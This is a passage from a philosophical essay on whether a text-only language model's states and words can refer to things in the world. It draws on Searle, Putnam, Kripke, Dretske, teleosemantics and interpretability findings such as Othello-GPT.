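John Searle answered a version of the parity reply in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). In his Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters so well that people outside take the answers for those of a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Some critics suggested putting the program in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replied that the person in the room would still only be manipulating symbols, without knowing that some come from a camera and others move the robot's arms. He added that by making this suggestion, the critics conceded that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols.

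Searle therefore treats text and camera input alike, and he denies that processing either one gives a program understanding. His argument doesn't support critics who think that sensors would give a language model what it lacks.

Suppose we now put the person inside a skull, with a record of the pulses in the optic nerve and a rulebook for deciding which pulses to send to the muscles. This setup is Choe's dark room with a rulebook added. The person would not know that there was a beaker in front of the eyes. If this ignorance showed that nothing in the system understood, then no one would ever have seen a beaker.

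Searle would not accept this extension. He imagined the person in the room simulating every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and he denied that this would produce understanding. In his view, brains understand because of their biological causal powers, not the pattern of signals they process. This is a principled way to separate brains from language models, but it does not depend on input. On his view, a computer connected to a living retina would still understand nothing, and a brain that received only telegraph messages might understand a good deal. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports that Searle (1984) also required an awareness of understanding, which is another condition on the system itself.

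Many philosophers reject the argument at an earlier point, saying that the person's ignorance shows nothing about the whole system, just as no single neuron needs to understand Chinese for a Chinese speaker to understand it. Searle answered that the person could memorize all the rules and still understand nothing. The dispute is the same whether the symbols come from a keyboard, a camera or a nerve.

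Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a similar difficulty for the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's proposal to connect symbols to sensory representations. Harnad compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that his proposal connects one set of representations to another. In a neural network, it would ground vectors in other vectors without explaining how any of them came to be about anything. The two authors look for that explanation in causal and historical relations to the world. Harnad's supporters can do the same, but they still need to explain how sensory states get their content.

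### The limits of the parity reply

Even if the reductio succeeds, it refutes only premise 2. A thermostat's state is also a function of its input, so being a function of the input isn't enough for meaning, and a defender of models has to make the positive case on other grounds. Premise 5 relies on our confidence that people perceive beakers, which we had long before anyone decoded a brain. We have no comparable confidence about language models.

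Premises 1 and 3 also need a correction, because neither a model's state nor a person's perceptual state depends on input alone. The model's state also depends on its trained weights, as the beaker experiment's comparison with random networks showed, and the person's also depends on innate structure. If θ stands for the model's weights, the bound becomes MI(*W*; *S*) ≤ MI(*W*; *X*, θ). The weights make no difference for a coin tossed after training, since they carry no information about that toss, but they might contribute nearly all the information about a lasting fact, such as that liquids flow downwards. The same formula works for people if θ stands for what they have inherited.

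This correction allows people a head start, but that alone doesn't give them an advantage. *To Dissect an Octopus* points out that a learner can sometimes recover hidden states from observations alone if it starts with suitable assumptions about how those states produce the observations. It adds that nearly every learning system starts with some assumptions, and that the octopus might have them in its DNA.

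The objector has a better case about the source of the assumptions. Natural selection operates through more than the senses. An animal that fails to see the edge of a cliff falls off it, whatever its eyes registered, and leaves fewer descendants. The cliff has helped shape the species' vision without being a signal to that animal. Nothing like this happened to the models in the beaker experiment.

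## The appeal to causal contact

When you see a cat, light reflected from the cat helps cause your experience. A text-only model is causally connected to cats only through what people wrote. Many critics consider this difference decisive. Unlike the objection that language models only compute functions of their input, an objection based on this difference doesn't automatically apply to human perception, because it concerns what produced the input.

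### Why causes might fix content

Paul Grice made the classic argument for a causal condition on seeing in "The Causal Theory of Perception" (1961). Imagine that someone stimulates your visual cortex so that you seem to see a clock on a shelf, and that by coincidence there is a matching clock on the shelf. You don't see that clock, because you would have had the same experience if the shelf had been empty. Grice concluded that people perceive an object only if it helps to cause their experience in the right way. The sun helps to cause your visual experiences in daylight, but you aren't seeing the sun when you look at your hand. Grice thought we could indicate the right way by giving examples and leave the details to specialists.

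The philosopher Dennis Stampe applied the idea to representation in general in a 1977 paper that did much to start the current debate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. If Judy has an identical twin, Trudy, a photograph of Judy looks equally like both sisters. It is a photograph of Judy because she played the right part in producing it. On the syntax reading of the objection, a list with seven slots could describe seven beakers or seven bank accounts. The photograph example suggests an answer, which is that the list is about beakers if beakers caused its entries.

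A theory this simple leaves no room for mistakes, as with the frog whose state might just mean "fly or bee". Jerry Fodor's solution was asymmetric dependence, which Goldstein and Levinstein explain with zebras and painted mules. Zebras cause people to think "zebra", and so do mules painted with stripes, but the mules' effect depends on the zebras' effect and not the other way round. If zebras didn't tend to produce the thought, painted mules wouldn't produce it either, but zebras would still produce it if painted mules stopped fooling anyone. This asymmetry makes the thought about zebras, so anyone who has it in front of a painted mule is wrong.

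Philosophers have not agreed on this or any other way of separating the causes that fix content from the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a recurring worry that the attempts already rely on the notion of meaning they are meant to explain. Hilary Putnam raised a version of this worry against Fodor in a lecture, *A Theory of Reference*. He argued that we rely on our own interests when we pick out one of an event's many causes as *the* cause, so Fodor's theory already assumes minds that are interested in things.

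Even if Fodor's theory works, it doesn't clearly exclude text-only models. A writer who mistakes a painted mule for a zebra may write "zebra", and that word will set off the same activity in a model as any other "zebra". But the writer chose the word only because English speakers use it for zebras. The mule's influence on the model therefore depends on the zebras' influence, just as it does in a person, although other people did all the looking. Critics would have to explain why a dependence that runs through other people doesn't count. (Causal theories also have to explain why the content is the zebra and not the word or the retinal image, but that difficulty affects perception as well.)

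### Transducers and direct coupling

Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem, thought the crucial step happens at a system's surface, where transducers turn one kind of physical signal into another, as the retina turns light into electrical activity. He argued that transduction is a physical process, not symbol manipulation, so no computer can do it merely by running a program. A simulated retina doesn't detect light, just as a simulated furnace doesn't heat a house. Harnad used this point against Searle's Chinese room argument. The person in the room can carry out any program by hand but can't do what a retina does by following rules, so the argument doesn't apply to a robot whose abilities depend partly on real transducers.

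Harnad is right that detecting light isn't computation. But a keyboard is also a transducer, since it turns key presses into electrical signals. It differs from a retina in responding to fingers rather than to light from cats. Transduction matters here only if it matters what the transducer responds to, so the appeal to transduction depends on the appeal to causal contact.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, state the demand for contact most formally. They list three things that ground human language and that models lack: direct causal and perceptual coupling with the world, bodily skill, and membership of a community whose members answer for what they say. In their diagram of sets and relations, an arrow *x*: *H* → *W*, which they call experience, connects the set *H* of people's epistemic situations to the set *W* of possible worlds. The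 model's route has no arrow for experience. It runs from a person's prompt through tokens and a trained network to an output, which a human reader interprets as a claim about *W*. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models don't solve the grounding problem but get around it by exploiting text whose authors had already solved it.

The diagram expresses this conclusion without proving it. Strictly defined, *x* maps a person's state of uncertainty to the set of worlds compatible with that state. The definition doesn't mention causes, and one could define a similar relation for a model that maps the decoded state "the second beaker is empty" to all the worlds where that is true. The dispute is over whether such a relation belongs to the model or only to the people who study it.

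The main example Floridi and colleagues give also weakens the demand for *direct* contact. They write that a person might learn that Paris is the capital of France by visiting Paris, but also from maps, documents and conversations. Since they accept that testimony can connect someone to the city, they need a reason why it connects a human reader and not a model. Their reason is that the reader has perceived and handled other things and takes part in social life. That is a sensible reply, but it no longer requires contact with Paris itself, only with other things in the world.

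Some proponents of this objection also deny that robots and models with cameras are grounded, because these process digital representations instead of having the "experiential access" that people have. But a retina also passes on an encoded signal, so these proponents can't be relying on a causal difference. Their distinction depends instead on the word "experiential", which adds a condition about felt experience.

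### Same brain, different causes

Putnam made the strongest case for causal contact in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He imagined that all sentient beings have always been brains in a vat. Automatic machinery, which nobody designed, feeds their nerve endings the signals that ordinary life would have produced. One of these brains thinks "there is a tree in front of me". No tree has ever helped cause this or any other thought in the vat. Putnam argued that the brain's word "tree" therefore doesn't refer to trees. At most it refers to trees in the shared illusion, or to whatever in the machinery regularly produces the experience of a tree.

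Let *X* be every signal that has ever reached a brain through its nerves, and let *S* = *f*(*X*) be the brain's resulting state. Suppose an ordinary brain and one in a vat work the same way and have received the same signals. Then *f*, *X* and *S* are the same for both, and only the causes of *X* differ. If Putnam is right, the ordinary brain is thinking about trees and the one in the vat isn't, so *f*, *X* and *S* don't determine what the state refers to.

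Putnam's argument supports the appeal to causal contact, since the ordinary brain and the brain in the vat differ only in what causes their input. It also undermines the input-function objection. Both brains' states are functions of their input, but only the ordinary brain's state refers to trees, so being a function of input doesn't determine whether a state refers. A critic who uses Putnam's argument against language models has to drop the objection that their states are functions of text and ask what produced the text.

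In the same book, Putnam also considered a machine similar to a language model. He described a Turing test for reference, which a machine passes if people can't tell from conversation that it isn't referring to things as a person does. He denied that passing would be enough to show that it refers. The machine might talk beautifully about the New England countryside and still be unable to recognize an apple tree in front of it. It only turns sentences into other sentences, and two such machines connected to each other could keep talking if the rest of the world disappeared. Putnam acknowledged that the machine has a causal link to apples, because its programmers had seen some, but he thought the link was far too weak. The same machine could conceivably have existed in a world without apples and, more importantly, it would go on talking about apples in the same way if all apples ceased to exist.

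A model trained on people's writing has a stronger causal link to apples than that. If apples had been blue, people would have written that they were blue, and the model would have learned to output the same. Putnam's other objection is harder to answer. If every apple vanished after training, the model's weights would not change, and its output would reflect the loss only if a prompt reported it. But a sailor without a radio would also go on talking about apples for months, and people still talk about Aristotle though he no longer exists. Whether someone's talk would change if a thing stopped existing is a reasonable test of whether they are keeping track of it, but too strict a test of whether their words refer to it.

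### Contact at one or more removes

Goldstein and Levinstein defend text-only models partly by appealing to indirect causal contact. Cats cause text about cats, and that text causes activity in a model, so cats are among the causes of that activity. A person's experience of a cat also results from a causal chain, which includes light and nerve signals but, unlike the chain through text, doesn't pass through other minds.

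Their second reply is that a state can represent an object that didn't cause it. They take an example from Stampe. A fall in air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings on a storm. The reading represents the storm, although the storm is neither its cause nor its effect.

Suppose someone writes "empty the second beaker", gives the text to a model, and then empties the beaker. The writer's decision caused both the text and the empty beaker, just as low pressure causes both a barometer's reading and a storm. The model's activity could therefore indicate that the beaker is empty, even though the empty beaker had no part in producing that activity. People rely on common causes too. If you see black clouds and expect rain, the rain hasn't caused your expectation, because it hasn't fallen yet.

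The barometer example weakens the causal condition but doesn't remove it, because the instrument is still in contact with the air. One can also argue that the barometer represents only the pressure, and that people who know about weather infer the storm from it.

The condition is harder to defend in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists mathematical relations and words for things that don't exist among the standard objections to causal theories. Numbers don't cause anything, and no unicorn has ever caused a thought about unicorns. The beakers in an invented story likewise had no influence on the text, and a person who reads it has no more contact with them than a model has. A critic can answer that the person has encountered other beakers, and that contact with a kind of thing is enough to think about imaginary examples of it. This answer works for beakers but not for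 quarks, which nobody has perceived and which most people know only from what physicists have said or written.

### Reference through other people

Saul Kripke and Putnam developed an account of such cases in the 1970s. In Kripke's version, someone names a thing and others learn the name from one another, forming a chain that leads back to the thing. People at the end of the chain can refer to the thing by that name even if nearly everything they believe about it is false. Putnam added that we rely on experts. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he meant elms, because other English speakers could tell the difference.

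Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this account to language models. Suppose that Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads in a one-sentence article that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke repeats this in a text message. The message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result, but it is still about Peano, even though Luke's only substantial belief about him fits Gödel better. If ants at a picnic happened to leave a trail in the shape of the same sentence, the trail would not be about anyone, because it lacks the history that connects Luke's words to Peano.

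Bender and Koller argued that a learner can't recover meaning from a corpus that contains only expressions. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a corpus contains expressions *with histories*, and that a history can fix what a word refers to even if the learner, like Luke, has no access to it. This answers a slightly different argument, because Bender and Koller asked what a system can learn, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words it produces refer.

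Such a chain must pass along more than accurate information. If people pass on the answer to a yes-or-no question, and each independently reverses it 10 percent of the time, the answer is right with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2 after *n* retellings. That is 90 percent after one retelling, 66 percent after five and 51 percent after twenty, which is barely above chance. Yet if the question was about Peano, the twentieth person is still talking about Peano. So on a theory that ties content to information, text-only models have less content as the chains get longer, whereas on Kripke's account the length makes no difference.

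Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion using Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Even before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, "water" meant H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because people had given the name to those liquids. Chalmers imagines two physically identical thinkers, one on each planet, who have no senses and communicate only in text. He argues that the one on Earth would refer to H₂O and the other to XYZ. The case resembles the brain in a vat, with words in place of nerve signals, but here the argument favours the text-only system, because a community of speakers connects it to the liquid. Chalmers says the same may well be true of language models.

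### The internalist answer

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the whole approach. They work in the internalist tradition in linguistics, which explains meaning by what happens in speakers' minds. On their view, it is people who refer, not words, and to refer with words people need a grammar, concepts and communicative intentions. Someone reading Luke's message sees exactly the same kind of marks as someone reading the ants' trail, but the two readers differ in what they think produced the marks.

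They also argue that causal histories suit only a narrow class of words, mainly names and words for natural kinds. It is hard to say what a causal history of "democracy" would trace back to. "Here" and "now" depend on where and when someone is speaking, and a language model isn't anywhere in the relevant sense. This is a fair limit on Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, since its main examples are all names and words for natural kinds. A less convincing objection is that models process tokens, which often aren't words and so can't have the histories that words have. One model's tokenizer, for example, splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". But a telegraph operator sends "Peano" one letter at a time, and the recipient is still causally connected to Peano.

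Baggio and Murphy don't think people can ignore the question of what a model's words refer to. If "Peano" in a biography written by a model refers to nobody, readers can call the biography's statements true or false only by supplying their own interpretation. They suggest treating the characters that models play in conversation, rather than the models themselves, as members of the linguistic community, at least when checking what those characters say.

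Internalism doesn't support the appeal to causal contact. If the state of a speaker's mind determines what the speaker refers to, then contact with cats isn't what gives people's words their meaning. Baggio and Murphy argue that language models lack the right cognitive systems and can't form communicative intentions. Both claims are about how models work, and seeing a cat would not by itself give a model those systems or the ability to form those intentions.

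### Can a model borrow reference?

Speakers can borrow reference through testimony only if some speakers have reference of their own. If everyone who used the name "Peano" had got it from someone else, and nobody had ever met him or otherwise singled him out, there would be no reference to pass on. Most causal theorists would go further and say that thought comes before language. On their view, a stop sign has *derived* meaning, which people gave it by agreement, whereas thoughts have *underived* meaning. One reason for this view is that infants and animals seem to represent things without having a language.

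Floridi and colleagues are right, then, that whatever connects a text-only model to the world came from people. They add that "inheritance is not possession", but getting reference from others doesn't show that someone lacks it. Everyone alive today inherited the name "Aristotle", and we can all use it to talk about him. A community of only text-only systems, with no people in its history, would have a real problem, but no existing model is in that position.

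A critic could still insist that each borrower must be able to refer to some things without borrowing. Luke has never met Peano, but he has met people and has presumably seen someone prove something. Mandelkern and Linzen test this by imagining Izzy, a human who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only link to the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. Over time he learns to use the screen as a competent English speaker would. They expect most people to agree that when Izzy writes about Peano, he refers to Peano.

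If this is right, not every borrower needs sensory contact. But Izzy is a conscious human who wants to get out, and the intuition that he refers may depend on that. The example removes contact but keeps everything else about a person, so it shows at most that lack of contact doesn't disqualify a language model, though something else might.

Intention is the most likely candidate for what reference needs beyond a causal chain. In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) points out that Kripke never thought a causal chain was enough. Kripke also required anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. The history of "Madagascar" supports him. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that the name once referred to part of the African mainland, and that its reference changed when Europeans misunderstood it and applied it to the island,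 even though the causal chain was unbroken.

Ostertag also argues that a word's history can't fix its reference even for the people who started the chain. Whenever anyone used "water" in the presence of H₂O, oxygen was there too, as part of the H₂O. The history of the word leads back to both, so history alone can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. He thinks deferring to chemists wouldn't help, partly because chemists use "water" differently in different contexts.

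The oxygen argument is good against the claim that reference is only a matter of history, but much weaker against the idea that models borrow reference. Whatever makes "water" refer to H₂O among English speakers was in place before any model was trained on the word, and a borrower doesn't have to establish it again. So a good deal depends on Kripke's requirement that borrowers have the right intentions. Ostertag accepts that if models can have those intentions, or if borrowers don't need them, nothing in principle stops models' words from referring, but he doubts that either condition holds.

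It is unclear how demanding the intention has to be. Small children use names successfully without being able to explain reference, so the intention can't require conscious reflection on one's linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that an implicit tendency to go along with the community's use might be enough. They leave open whether models have this tendency, and warn against expecting more of models than of children. They also mention Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's proposal that models don't belong to our linguistic communities but that their words refer anyway, because the models respond to whether their training data is intelligible.

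All of this concerns the words that models produce, not decoded world states. The difference matters because words can refer even when nothing inside the machine that produced them is about the same thing. When a photocopier reproduces a page about Peano, the name on the copy refers to Peano, but no part of the photocopier represents him. Mandelkern and Linzen explicitly set aside the related question of whether the model itself refers.

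Unlike a photocopier, a language model uses what it has read to work things out. In the beaker experiment, changing the vectors changed which instructions the model wrote next. Those vectors also have a causal history that leads back, through writers, to real beakers and liquids. The text in a photocopier has such a history too, but it doesn't affect what the photocopier does. It is still disputed whether having both the history and the effect is enough for borrowing, or whether a borrower must also defer to other speakers in some way. BART and T5 give little help in deciding this, because the experiment tested how they continued short texts, not how they respond when someone corrects their use of a word.

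## Whether a state is about the object or about the signal

When a writer describes a beaker, the writer's perceptions, beliefs and typed words come between the beaker and a model's vectors, and the vectors depend on all of them. When someone sees a cat, an image on the retina and pulses in the optic nerve come between the cat and activity in the visual cortex. The cat is the distal object, the more distant thing that the signal carries information about. The retinal image is a proximal signal, a stimulus at the system's surface. The cortical activity varies with both, so something has to explain why it is about the cat and not the image.

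Philosophers call this the distality problem. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* introduces it with the crudest causal theory of content, on which a state is about whatever reliably causes it. Cows reliably cause us to think of cows, but so do cow-shaped images on the retina, so the theory doesn't settle which of the two the thought is about.

If a state's content is whatever the state correlates with best, then its content is always the signal rather than the object, in people as well as in machines. Suppose a visual system computes *f*(*x*) from an input *x*, and let *A* be the set of all inputs that put it in state *s*. Then *s* occurs exactly when the input belongs to *A*. The correlation between *s* and cows is weaker, because a good model of a cow can also produce *s*. So anyone who thinks we see cows needs a different principle for deciding what a state is about.

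### Constancy across different signals

One answer appeals to perceptual constancy, the tendency of things to look the same even when the stimulation they produce changes. A sheet of paper looks white both outdoors and in a dim room, although it reflects far more light outdoors. *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* describes how the philosopher Fred Dretske used constancy in 1981 to explain why we hear a bell and not the movements of our own eardrums. He concluded that experience carries information about objects and not about the sense organs, since it can stay the same through large changes at those organs.

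A coin 24 millimetres across, seen face on from 40 centimetres, produces a circular image about 3.4 degrees wide. At 80 centimetres the circle is half as wide. Tilting the coin by an angle θ makes the image an ellipse whose height is about cos θ times its width, or half its width at 60 degrees. The coin still looks round and about the same size. An oval disc seen face on can produce the same outline as the tilted coin, but it usually looks oval, because shading and the slight difference between the two eyes' views reveal its orientation. The object's actual shape therefore explains the visual state better than the outline does.

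Garson describes a more general argument that Dretske gave in 1986. If a bacterium detects north with a single internal magnet, we have no principled way to say whether its state is about north or about the pull on the magnet. But suppose an animal can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either signal puts it in the same state. That state isn't about the visual signal, because the sound produces it just as well, and it isn't about the sound for the same reason. The least arbitrary answer is that the state is about the snake.

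A critic can still say that *R* is about the either-or condition "*S*₁ or *S*₂", which is a short version of the set *A*. Dretske replied that some animals keep learning new signs. A kangaroo rat might learn to recognize rattlesnakes by smell too, and later by some other sign. If *R* were about the list of signals, its content would change with each new one, but if *R* is about the snake, its content stays the same.

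Peter Schulte deals with the either-or condition differently. He takes the content of a perceptual state to be its most natural normal cause, meaning the least disjunctive one, or the most immediate if several are equally natural. Garson thinks the naturalness requirement is ad hoc and prefers Dretske's solution. Schulte defends his account against Garson in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022). Their disagreement matters for language models because Schulte's theory covers only sensory perception, whereas Dretske's argument requires only a system in which many signals lead to one state, a condition that text might meet.

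### Is paraphrase a kind of constancy?

Here are four ways to report one fact:

- The second beaker is empty.
- There's nothing left in beaker two.
- She poured away everything in the one next to the first beaker.
- Le deuxième bécher est vide.

These sentences have few words in common. If all four put a model in the same state, Dretske's reasoning suggests that the state isn't about any one of them. The sentence "Sam lied when he wrote that the second beaker is empty" corresponds to the oval disc. It contains the whole of the first sentence, but a model that follows the story should end up in a different state.

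A system has to discard information to treat different inputs as the same. Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, illustrates this with a speedometer with 100 equally likely readings, connected to a device that uses four tones to tell a learner when to change gear. A reading carries about 6.6 bits of information, but the third tone, which covers 25 speeds, carries only 2. Because of that loss, the device treats 32 and 43 miles an hour alike. A language model's vectors keep much information about the wording, so the full vectors will differ between paraphrases. For the model to treat paraphrases as the same, some component of the vectors that later layers use has to stay the same.

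Goldstein and Levinstein cite some evidence of such components. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the computations inside the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the same core features became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and that separate circuits for each language then put the answer into words. This is good evidence that the model has states that don't belong to any particular wording. However, it concerns concepts in general, and a model could have a stable feature for "empty" without keeping track of which beaker is empty.

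Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who decoded the coordinates of places from the activity of Llama 2 models and found that the results held up when they varied the prompt. That is weaker evidence of constancy, because a place's name can stay the same while the words around it change. Barenholtz showed that even vectors that record only which words appear near each other predict coordinates fairly well.

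Paraphrases also have more than one possible common cause. Every view of the coin is caused by the coin, but the four sentences about the beaker may all come from one person's belief about it, and if that belief is false, so are all four sentences. Schulte's rule is to choose the most immediate natural cause, which might well be the belief. So if a state stays constant across paraphrases, that shows it isn't about the words, but it could still be about the belief rather than the beaker.

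More varied text would help to distinguish a state about the beaker from a state about Sam's belief. Suppose Sam says in a story that the second beaker is empty, but the story then reports that it weighs much more than an empty one and that it splashed Sam's sleeve. If the model's state agrees with the weight and the splash, it isn't merely tracking what Sam believes. Vision resolves conflicts between cues in a similar way. The narrator could be wrong about everything, but several visual cues can also be misleading at once in an illusion.

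### What a state was selected to track

The other main answer is based on the system's history. Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan developed in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), explains content by function. On the usual account, a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait survived. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but animals have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood.

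Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this to neurons in the visual cortex that detect edges. Natural selection favoured these neurons because they carried information about edges, so detecting edges is their function. In Kanizsa's triangle, an arrangement of shapes that makes people see a triangle nobody drew, the neurons become active where there is no edge. Their activity is a mistake, like the frog's state when a bee sets it off. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, considers the explanation of error one of the advantages of teleosemantics over rival naturalistic theories.

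Karen Neander's main example is the toad, which has a group of midbrain cells that worms reliably activate. As Garson explains, Neander holds that a state is about something if a mechanism has the function of producing the state in response to that thing. She thinks the toad's state means that a small, elongated object is moving in the direction of its length, while other philosophers think it means "worm" or "edible snack". On all of these views, the state is about something outside the toad.

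However, function alone doesn't solve the distality problem. The mechanism activates the cells in response to worms *by* activating them in response to worm-shaped images on the retina, so it has the function of doing both. Neander therefore added a rule about information, under which the worm is the content because the image carries information about the worm but not vice versa.

The rule makes better sense on Dretske's definition of information, which Goldstein and Levinstein summarize. It can't be based on mutual information, which is the same in both directions. For Dretske, a signal carries the information that something is true only if that thing is certain given the signal and suitable background conditions. In a toad's normal surroundings, a worm-shaped image might guarantee a worm, but a worm doesn't guarantee any particular image, since it could be at another angle or behind the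 toad.

The same holds for text. If a writer is fully reliable, the sentence "the second beaker is empty" guarantees that the beaker is empty, but the beaker can be empty without anyone writing about it. Under Neander's rule, the model's state would then be about the beaker rather than the sentence, provided that the state has the function of responding to beakers.

Schulte objects that Neander's rule can select too remote a cause as what a state is about. Suppose an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads evolved to catch red insects because they need potassium. The redness carries information about the potassium, so under the rule the toad's visual state would be about potassium, which the toad can't see. Neander wanted such states to be about visible properties. Garson considers this a question about which property the state attributes to the insect, not a distality problem,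 which concerns how far back in the causal chain the represented object is.

### Selected to predict tokens

Despite its other difficulties, the toad example shows that a state can have the function of responding to a signal and, through it, to an object. So a critic who shows that training selected a language model's states for handling text must also show that it did not select them for responding to the things the text is about.

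Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is selection of the relevant kind. It keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection keeps traits that help organisms survive and reproduce. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while the training algorithm steers each change towards lower error. Even if they are right, predicting tokens is still the obvious candidate for what training selects for.

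Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting the next token the model's *proximate* function and argue that a model can also have *ultimate* functions, which it performs by predicting tokens. Their more tentative argument concerns pre-training, the initial stage in which a model only predicts text. There are far more descriptions of situations than situations. If there are ten ways to state what each of seven beakers contains, one arrangement of beakers has ten million descriptions. A model could memorize what tends to follow each description, but it would need much less capacity to learn the 70 phrases, work out the arrangement and predict from that. Training a network of limited size therefore favours internal states that track the situation and ignore the wording.

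Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues (2023) trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes could read the contents of the squares from the network's activity with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When other researchers altered this activity as if a piece belonged to the other player, the predicted moves changed to match. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of tracking the board, but they expect pre-training to produce such functions only in limited domains.

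Othello is an easy case, though, because the rules and the list of moves determine the position, so an accurate model of the transcript can't be wrong about the game. But a text can misdescribe a beaker, and when writers are mistaken, a model predicts their words better by tracking what they believe. Tracking the facts may also help, because one fact can explain why thousands of writers agree. The economy argument supports states about what produces the wording, but some of these might be about the writers' beliefs rather than the facts.

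Coelho Mollo and Millière rely more on post-training, which developers use to turn a text predictor into a chatbot. In their simplified example, people compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one. An algorithm then makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. This favours internal states that carry information about how things are, because they help the model give true answers. Carrying that information becomes the states' function, which gives them a standard of correctness outside the text. The model can still make mistakes, because a state can fail to perform its function.

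Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same test to images. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, receives sensory input, but its training puts no obvious pressure on it to track anything beyond what the matching requires, so its states might be about patterns of pixels. In a Brains blog post about the work, they stress that a model with image input still needs the right learning history.

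Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that tuning on ratings, a relatively marginal procedure, should determine whether a model's states have content, since pre-training accounts for most of what makes models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content doesn't depend on impressiveness, because very simple organisms have states with content. This seems right, but brief tuning would have to give new functions to states that formed long before it, and it may do so only for the states that affect the ratings.

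*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises a more serious objection. It accepts the teleosemantic framework but argues that pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning makes their states represent human beliefs rather than the world.

Suppose all the raters believe a beaker is empty when it is full. The training algorithm will reward the answer "empty", because the beaker affects the reward only by affecting the raters. In evolution, by contrast, a worm affects which toads survive regardless of the image on their retinas, just as a cliff affects the survival of animals that fail to see it.

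This is a difference between evolution and training on ratings, but it doesn't separate people from models in general, because children also learn a great deal from adults' approval, and adults are sometimes wrong. If raters check a beaker before they choose an answer, its contents help to explain which states training keeps. If the reward came directly from scales under the beaker, it wouldn't depend on any rater's belief. Whether a model's functions involve objects themselves or only raters' beliefs about them would then depend on how its developers reward it, and might vary from topic to topic.

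### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson described the best-known problem for historical theories. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. This duplicate, Swampman, walks, talks and reacts to a beaker exactly as Davidson would, but he has no history of evolution or learning. If functions come from history, his states have no functions and therefore no content. Davidson himself thought that Swampman's sounds would mean nothing, but many philosophers find this very hard to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which naturalistic colleagues gave the case as their most important reason for not adopting teleosemantics.

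Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the unpopular answer and apply it to models. If a new network's random initial weights happened to match those of a fully trained chatbot, the two would give the same answers. On their view, the chatbot's states can still have content while those of the untrained duplicate have none. A short period of fine-tuning would begin to give the duplicate's states content.

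They also consider a model that has only been pre-trained but, by luck, has the same weights as the finished chatbot. It would have whatever content pre-training can provide, but not the content the chatbot got from human ratings.

In each pair, the two networks compute the same function of the same input, so a probe would give identical results for both. If a historical theory is correct, researchers also need to know how a network got its weights before they can say whether a decoded state has content. The same is true of brains, since a scanner couldn't distinguish Davidson from Swampman.

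Critics who deny content to language models because of how training selected their states must also deny it to Swampman. Those who are sure that Swampman sees the beaker in front of him need another reason to think that a model's states aren't about beakers. They could cite constancy, since Swampman's visual system would treat different views of the coin alike from the moment he appeared. But that leads back to the question of whether a model shows the same kind of constancy across paraphrases.

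### When a structural match counts as content

Some researchers argue that a model represents part of the world because its internal states have the same structure as that part. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places are strongly connected, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the places. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks when such a match would give a text-only model content about the world. Since structural matches are easy to find, he requires the system to *exploit* the match.

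Exploitation has two parts. The first is causal sensitivity, which means the relations between internal states must affect later processing. Neurons might differ slightly in colour in a way that happens to match something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of a neuron. The second is success relevance, which means the system must do better at its task *because* its internal structure matches the thing in question. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain could match the distances between some asteroids, but this wouldn't help the frog catch anything.

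Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) as evidence of causal sensitivity. They found a vector that a model added to its internal activity when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model was processing "China" pushed it towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 percent of cases on this task, so it captures only part of what the model does. Williams takes the evidence as a hint that models are sensitive to relations between vectors, and says researchers would have to check each kind of relation separately.

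The distality problem arises again with success relevance. A model's internal arrangement of colour words, for instance, may match the arrangement of the colours only because it matches how people use the words. To find out which match explains the model's success, we first have to know what counts as success. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would succeed at predicting the most likely next word but fail at naming the capital.

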